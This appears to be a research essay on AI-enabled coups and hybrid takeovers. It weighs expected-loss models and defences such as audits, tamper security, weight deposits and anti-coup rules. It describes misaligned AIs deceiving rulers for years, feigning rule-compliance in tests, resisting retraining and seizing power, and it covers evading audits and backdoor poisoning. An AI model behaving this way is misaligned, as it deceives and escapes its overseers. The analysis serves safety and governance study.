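|---|---|---|---|---|
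| **OpenBrain's chief with a loyal AI** | The chief | The chief | The chief | There is none |
| **OpenBrain's chief with a misaligned AI** | The chief, with his AI's encouragement | The chief | The AI, from early 2028 | When he first tries to overrule it |
| **A president with a misaligned army** | The president | The president | The AI, possibly from the purge of officials | When it first refuses an order |
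| **Governments that host Agent-4** | Agent-4 | The governments | Agent-4 and its AI partners, after their settlement | Over the following decades, as some of the regimes fall |
| **Mir Jafar in Bengal** | Mir Jafar, his fellow plotters and the East India Company | Mir Jafar | The Company, by 1760 at the latest | In 1760, when the Company replaces him |

The record distinguishes the two versions of the chief's story. It also shows how long each ruler was mistaken, which none of the four taxonomies covers. That period matters because plotters, or anyone trying to stop them, could act during it if they knew the truth. In Bengal, the period lasted at most three years.

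The first column is the weakest, because a single name doesn't show how far an AI adviser encouraged the plot. The problem with the third column is that control can pass gradually. In 1758 Mir Jafar still appointed officials and commanded troops, but he could not safely have quarrelled with the Company, so neither his name nor the Company's would have been quite right that year.

Nobody has tested whether different people would fill in such a record the same way. Slattery and colleagues say they haven't formally tested this for their own categories with outside users either. Their categories have fixed answers, though, so they could count how often each one appears: 42% of risks in the frameworks are attributed to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The record could use fixed answers too (human, AI, both or unknown), with a date beside each, but it would lose some detail.

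Scenario writers and historians can fill in every column because they know the ending. For a coup in progress, the entry under "who is in control" would nearly always have to be "unknown". Investigators could replace that column with questions they might be able to answer, such as who could switch the AI off on a given date and whether anyone had tried. Even a successful shutdown would not show that the ruler was in control, since an AI with copies elsewhere could let the ruler switch it off for a day.

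## Whether preventing coups lowers the risk of AI takeover

Preventing a human coup also prevents the hybrid takeover that would have started with it, but it may not make an AI takeover less likely overall. The misaligned AI would still exist and might gain power another way. A dictator might even have made an AI takeover less likely, for instance by ending the race that was making the AI's developers careless.

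### Could a coup head off something worse?

When Davidson announced Forethought's coup report online, he wrote that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, coups would deserve more work because so few people were studying them. A critic replied that this doesn't follow, and that a human takeover "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". The critic thought most of the risk of AI takeover comes from competition that pushes developers to hurry, which a successful coup would end. The critic argued that if a human takeover would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover nearly all of it, anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should welcome more human takeovers.

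That 10% threshold holds only if coups are as common in futures heading for an AI takeover as in futures that aren't. Finnveden thinks successful coups would mostly happen where there would otherwise have been no AI takeover. He argues that an AI that hands power to a plotter is probably aligned, and if so, the plotter's country would probably have avoided an AI takeover anyway. Finnveden agrees that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup. But part of that drop comes from learning that the AI is probably aligned, which would have been just as true without the coup.

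The invented numbers below illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that without any coups, 20 of 100 possible futures end in AI takeover, with a loss of 1 each, and the other 80 end safely with no loss, so the total loss is 20. Now suppose instead that 10 of the 100 futures have a successful human coup, and that a plotter who stays in power causes a loss of 0.1.

| What the 10 coups replace | AI takeovers without a coup | Plotters the AI displaces | Plotters who stay in power | Total loss |
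|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No coups happen** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **2 AI takeovers and 8 safe futures (in proportion)** | 18 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| **10 safe futures** | 20 | 0 | 10 | 21 |
| **10 safe futures, and the AI displaces 3 plotters** | 20 | 3 | 7 | 23.7 |
| **5 AI takeovers and 5 safe futures** | 15 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| **5 AI takeovers and 5 safe futures, and the AI displaces 5 plotters** | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20.5 |

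If the coups replace futures in proportion, they prevent two AI takeovers and together do as much harm as one, so the total falls to 19, as the critic expects. If they replace only safe futures, as in the purest form of Finnveden's argument, the total rises to 21. If the AI then displaces three of the ten plotters, each of those three hybrid takeovers does as much harm as any other AI takeover, and the total reaches 23.7.

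More generally, let *h* be the loss from a lasting human takeover, *d* the share of plotters whom the AI displaces, and *k* the share of coups that replace an AI takeover. Then each coup changes the total loss, on average, by:

*h*(1 − *d*) + *d* − *k*

If *h* is 0.1 and the AI displaces no plotters, coups reduce the loss when *k* is above 0.1, the critic's threshold. In the proportional case, *k* is 0.2, and coups no longer reduce the loss if the AI displaces more than one plotter in nine. The critic's argument therefore holds only if hybrid takeovers are rare.

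Another participant in the discussion doubted that a coup would lower the remaining risk of AI takeover by much, because the race between countries would go on and a misaligned AI might keep using its human ruler for a while. The participant gave more weight to a third reason, that a coup would be a sign of poor precautions against AI takeover. Almost nobody wants a coup, and practical measures to prevent one, such as better security and audits, would also make an AI takeover less likely. A country that lets a coup happen has neglected these measures, so it has probably neglected basic alignment work as well.

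Finnveden replied that AI would have to be very capable before anyone could stage such a coup. If the country also had a big lead over its rivals, it could probably end the international race soon after the coup, and a leader willing to overthrow his own government would be willing to do that too. He accepted that this argument doesn't work if the race is close.

The point about neglect could support either side. If coups happen mainly in careless countries, many of them replace AI takeovers, as the critic's argument requires. But the AI in those countries is misaligned, and it may displace the plotter. In the table, the total falls to 16 if five coups each prevent an AI takeover, but stays at 20.5 if they only postpone one. A dictator without rivals could in principle stop and have his AI examined and fixed. But he would have to suspect a problem and find experts willing to work for him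 after the coup had driven many of them out.

A measure against coups can also directly change the number of AI takeovers, and this may matter more than the effects of the coups it prevents. In the proportional case, ten coups reduce the loss from 20 to 19. A measure that stopped all ten would return the loss to 20, but the loss would be 18 if the measure also averted two AI takeovers, or 22 if it caused two more. Finnveden advises people who think human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover to look carefully at this side effect for each measure, because he expects it to vary a lot.

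### Which outcome would be worse?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. His argument begins with how people and AIs get their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, he argues, and ordinary life still does when people can get away with them. By contrast, developers reward AI for being helpful and honest, and can watch its behaviour, and to some extent its reasoning, far more closely than any society watches its members. He also finds the AI systems of the time kinder and more patient than most people.

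The comparison should be between the AIs and the people who would actually seize power, though, and an average AI probably wouldn't. Davidson thinks AI values might vary much more than human ones, so even if the average AI is better than the average person, the AIs bad enough to seize power could be worse than the people who would. But he doubts that bad values are the main reason an AI would do so. Whether an AI seizes power depends more on whether it respects the law, people's freedom and its overseers' authority than on what it ultimately wants. Developers could fail to teach it that respect and still give it decent aims.

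Davidson also expects the kind of people who seize countries to be unusually self-obsessed and manipulative. Some might hurt others out of revenge or sadism, which he thinks an AI is unlikely to do. A human ruler is also more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, but could avoid many of them by taking an AI's advice.

Davidson raises several objections to his own view. Some people behave badly mainly to get ahead, and might behave better once nobody could threaten them. A growing share of AI training consists of automated tasks that reward finishing the work rather than kindness, so later models might care about clear plans, efficient use of resources and meeting deadlines. An AI with these drives might spend much of the future on things that people would find worthless. A critic of his reasoning pointed out that a coup carried out by AI might need less political manoeuvring and more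 technical skill than past coups, so it might not favour ruthless people.

The optimistic half of Davidson's argument doesn't fit an AI in a hybrid takeover well. That AI has deceived people for years and helped to jail officials or clear protesters, which an AI with decent aims would have had strong reasons to refuse. The plotters may also have removed some of the training meant to make it kind, because it would get in their way. Its values are probably worse than those of an average AI that takes over, though nobody can say by how much.

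If a human takeover is worse than an AI takeover, coups can't reduce the total loss. With a loss of 1.2 for each plotter who stays in power, ten coups in the example raise the total to 30 if they replace safe futures and AI takeovers in proportion, and to 32 if they replace only safe futures. If the AI displaces three of the plotters in the second case, the total falls slightly, to 31.4. Davidson told Filan that whether someone would prefer a permanent president or the misaligned AI that replaces him depends on philosophical considerations.

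### Davidson's 10%

The critic's case is a close call on Davidson's rough figures of about 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States and about the same for AI takeover. If 10 of 100 futures would otherwise end in AI takeover, ten coups that replaced futures with and without a takeover in proportion to their numbers would prevent one. The coups would also cause one between them, leaving the total unchanged. If an AI displaced any of the plotters, the coups would raise the total.

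He reached the coup figure in the conversation by considering what the plotters would need. A powerful person has to do something really egregious before the world puts checks in place, and the plot has to work technically, which includes being confident that the AI isn't secretly misaligned. He suggested about 40% for each step, which multiplies to 16%, and called the result roughly 10%. Then he wondered whether it should be higher, because a head of state and a company chief are separate routes whose chances could be added together. If each route had a 16% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 29%. An estimate that can move from 10% to 29% within a few minutes is not much use for choosing between policies, but it does show why he won't dismiss the risk.

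Davidson ranks coups as the second most important danger from AI, after AI takeover, and as the most important once he accounts for how few people work on them. He also ranks them above terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons. He reasons that few people want everyone dead and nearly everyone powerful would try to stop those who do, whereas many people want more power and some of them will control the AI by default.

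### Audits

A government worried about coups might insist on many more audits than companies would run on their own. Finnveden gives this as his example of a measure against coups that would also be great for preventing AI takeover.

How much auditing helps depends on what the auditors look for. If they test only for loyalty to particular people, they can clear a model that has an accidental aim. If they look only for accidental aims and find none, their report could remove a plotter's main reason to hesitate, which is the fear that the model has aims of its own. A combined audit costs more but avoids both problems, to the extent that available tests can detect loyalties and accidental aims.

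The people being audited also shouldn't be able to prepare the model for the test. Davidson thinks the staff who shape a model's personality and goals are best placed to plant a loyalty. If they can read the testers' code, they can train the model to pass without the testers' help. He therefore wants companies to keep the two teams apart. Once AI does much of the training, companies would have to keep the test code from the AI as well.

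Davidson also suggests that companies deposit a copy of each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in a secure place outside the company. Inspectors could check that the copy is genuine by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the files, which change if anyone alters the weights. Filan proposed that computer chips could check that a company is running the model it says it is, and Davidson liked the idea. Because the stored copy could be tested later, a plotter would have to worry about tests that nobody has invented yet, and neither the plotter nor a misaligned AI could tamper with the copy. The deposit would do less to deter any person or AI that expects to be in control before better tests arrive.

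### Security against tampering

Most discussion of security at AI companies is about theft, but Davidson argues that the risk of coups also calls for attention to stopping people from changing a model without permission. Banerjee and Onni Aarne make a similar distinction in *AI Integrity* and find that far less work has gone into preventing tampering than theft. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly grew with model size, so the malicious documents are harder to find in a bigger training set.

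Their defences include strict limits on who can alter a model, logs that nobody can edit, records of where training data came from, and monitoring that assumes the model may already be compromised. They also want government teams to test these defences by attacking them. Nearly all of these measures would also hinder a misaligned AI trying to pass its aims on to its successor.

However, these measures stop only unauthorised changes, and a company's chief executive can usually authorise any change he wants. They would restrain him only if some changes also needed approval from people he couldn't dismiss and a copy of the logs were held outside the company. Strict security can even help a plotter. Forethought warns that executives or officials might use it to justify keeping the best AI to themselves.

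### Transparency

Filan asked whether measures alignment researchers already want, such as published evaluations, whistleblower protections and strong public institutes that test AI, would also help against coups. Davidson thought each would help and that together they would help a fair bit.

He noted that people worried about misalignment often look for rogue deployments, in which an AI runs somewhere nobody authorised, but that official deployments are the bigger worry for coups because the plotters authorise them. The same is true of a hybrid takeover, in which the AI runs where the plotters put it. A search for escaped copies might find nothing, but an outside record of how the largest blocks of computing power are used could reveal both a secret training run and an escaped AI.

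Employees can supply some of this information. Davidson wants them to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to ask for positive evidence that nobody is planting a secret loyalty in the AI. He worries about employees secretly altering the training to block a coup, because that is so similar to planting a loyalty. He would prefer a taboo on all secret changes. Employees will provide less protection as AI replaces them.

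Some people might object that transparency could hinder a company they trust to win the race and solve alignment. The online commenter who listed the plotters' risky steps addressed this objection, arguing that no single company or project deserves that much trust.

### Several suppliers or one national project

Davidson thinks two separate AI companies could provide much of the protection against coups that more companies would. The companies would train their models separately and have the models audit each other. An army could also use both companies' models, with one controlling a robot and the other able to shut it down. A plotter would then need both models to be loyal to him.

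This protection is less reliable against a misaligned AI, since both models may have the same fault or work together, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 do. The power to shut down robots is also dangerous, because a misaligned AI that had it could disable an army whenever it chose. And companies competing for military contracts have a reason to cut corners on safety.

The opposite policy would merge the leading companies into one national project. This would end the race within the country and might give researchers more time for alignment, but it would also put a few people in control of the best AI. The commenter guessed that such a project would raise the risk of human takeover and lower the risk from misaligned AI. This is the only place where Davidson sees a real conflict between the two concerns. He still thinks a project carefully designed to prevent coups would be better than the arrangements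 of 2025, when the companies faced few constraints and were poorly placed to refuse a president who might have demanded AI without safeguards. He thinks several companies under strict regulation would be better still.

Whether a national project reduces the total loss depends on how often the AI displaces the plotters and how bad a lasting human takeover is. Suppose the project prevents 4 of the 20 AI takeovers in the imagined futures but leads to 10 coups, all in futures that would otherwise have been safe. If an AI takeover is a loss of 1 and a lasting human takeover is a loss of 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 17 when every plotter stays in power. If the AI displaces 4 of the 10, the total rises to 20.6 and the project does harm. If a lasting human takeover is also a loss of 1, the total is 26 even without any hybrid takeovers.

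Whoever runs a national project also decides how seriously to take the danger of coups, and could use that danger as a pretext. One commenter imagined leaders who, in the name of preventing someone else's coup, install their allies as supervisors of AI companies, move against people they dislike and speed up the race with China. Another replied that only one small group can win this way and any given person is very unlikely to be in it, so nearly everyone does better by helping to prevent all coups. That is good advice for most people, but a president who already commands the army may think he has a good chance of winning.

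### Rules that forbid AI to help seize power

Developers can also tell the AI to refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, both contain such rules. An AI that refuses could restrain a plotter, as soldiers and officials once did by refusing to take part.

A simple version of the rule would have AI obey the law. Filan worried that this could make countries too stable, since the United States exists because colonies broke away from Britain illegally. He also pointed out that the law is often unclear. The US Constitution, for example, mentions an army and a navy but no air force. Davidson admitted that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He asked what an automated army should do if California declared independence unlawfully with wide public support. The army's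 designers can't avoid this question, because the army will do something whether or not they decide in advance.

He suggested that an AI could act on its prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. Without that condition, judges who had joined a coup could order the AI to join it too. But the AI then has to decide who is acting in good faith, and a misaligned AI could use that freedom to justify disobeying whomever it liked.

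### Refusing orders and accepting correction

People worried about AI takeover want an AI that lets its overseers retrain it or switch it off, while people worried about coups want one that refuses illegitimate orders from anyone. These goals conflict when the overseer is plotting the coup. If the AI accepts any retraining, the overseer can train it to stop refusing. If it resists retraining to preserve its rule against illegitimate orders, nobody can fix a mistake in that rule, and from the outside the AI looks just like a misaligned one protecting its own aims.

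Participants in the online discussion of the coup report disagreed about which danger to accept. One thought people should always be able to adjust an AI's aims, because a mistake in an AI that acted on fixed values could never be undone. Another thought that training AIs not to help with coups was too useful to give up, but accepted that as AIs became smarter and attempts to subvert them more elaborate, such training would increasingly amount to giving them values of their own, which would eventually become unsafe without better methods.

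As a compromise, the AI could refuse to take part without fighting back. It would decline to write the plan or fly the drones but still let people retrain it or shut it down. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this approach. Under it, Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic asks, and should not deceive its overseers or resist shutdown.

The compromise works only if no one person controls the retraining. The AI's refusal will do little more than delay a chief who can quietly order a new training run. So the rule needs other safeguards, such as records of every training run and a requirement that several independent people approve changes to it. One commenter also suggested that companies never build a version that refuses nothing, like the Agent-3 that encourages OpenBrain's chief. A reply called this plausible. Companies could give their own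 staff useful but limited models, remove the limits only for specific safety tests, and delete each unrestricted model afterwards.

### An AI that only pretends to accept the rule

A company can reward a model for following a rule against helping with coups, but the rule restrains only an AI that has really adopted it. A misaligned AI can recite the rule and refuse to help in tests, then help with a real coup when that would serve its aims.

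The rules therefore work best where alignment has succeeded, and the coups they prevent there are ones that would have left the plotters in power. In the earlier case with ten coups in safe futures and three displaced plotters, the total loss was 23.7. If the rules stop all seven coups whose AI is aligned and none of the three whose AI is feigning loyalty, the number of coups falls by 70%, but the loss falls only to 23. The remaining coups are all hybrids. If a lasting human takeover were as bad as an AI takeover, the same rules would reduce the loss from 30 to 23.

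Training models to refuse to help with coups could still give a plotter reason to distrust a model that agrees to help, if he thinks about it. If a model trained this way agrees to help him overthrow the government and nobody has retrained it, then the training failed, he talked the model out of the rule, or the model has its own reasons to want a coup. None of these is a reason to trust it with an army. If he has had the rule trained away first, the model's agreement is much weaker evidence of whether he can trust it, because a loyal AI and one feigning loyalty would both agree.
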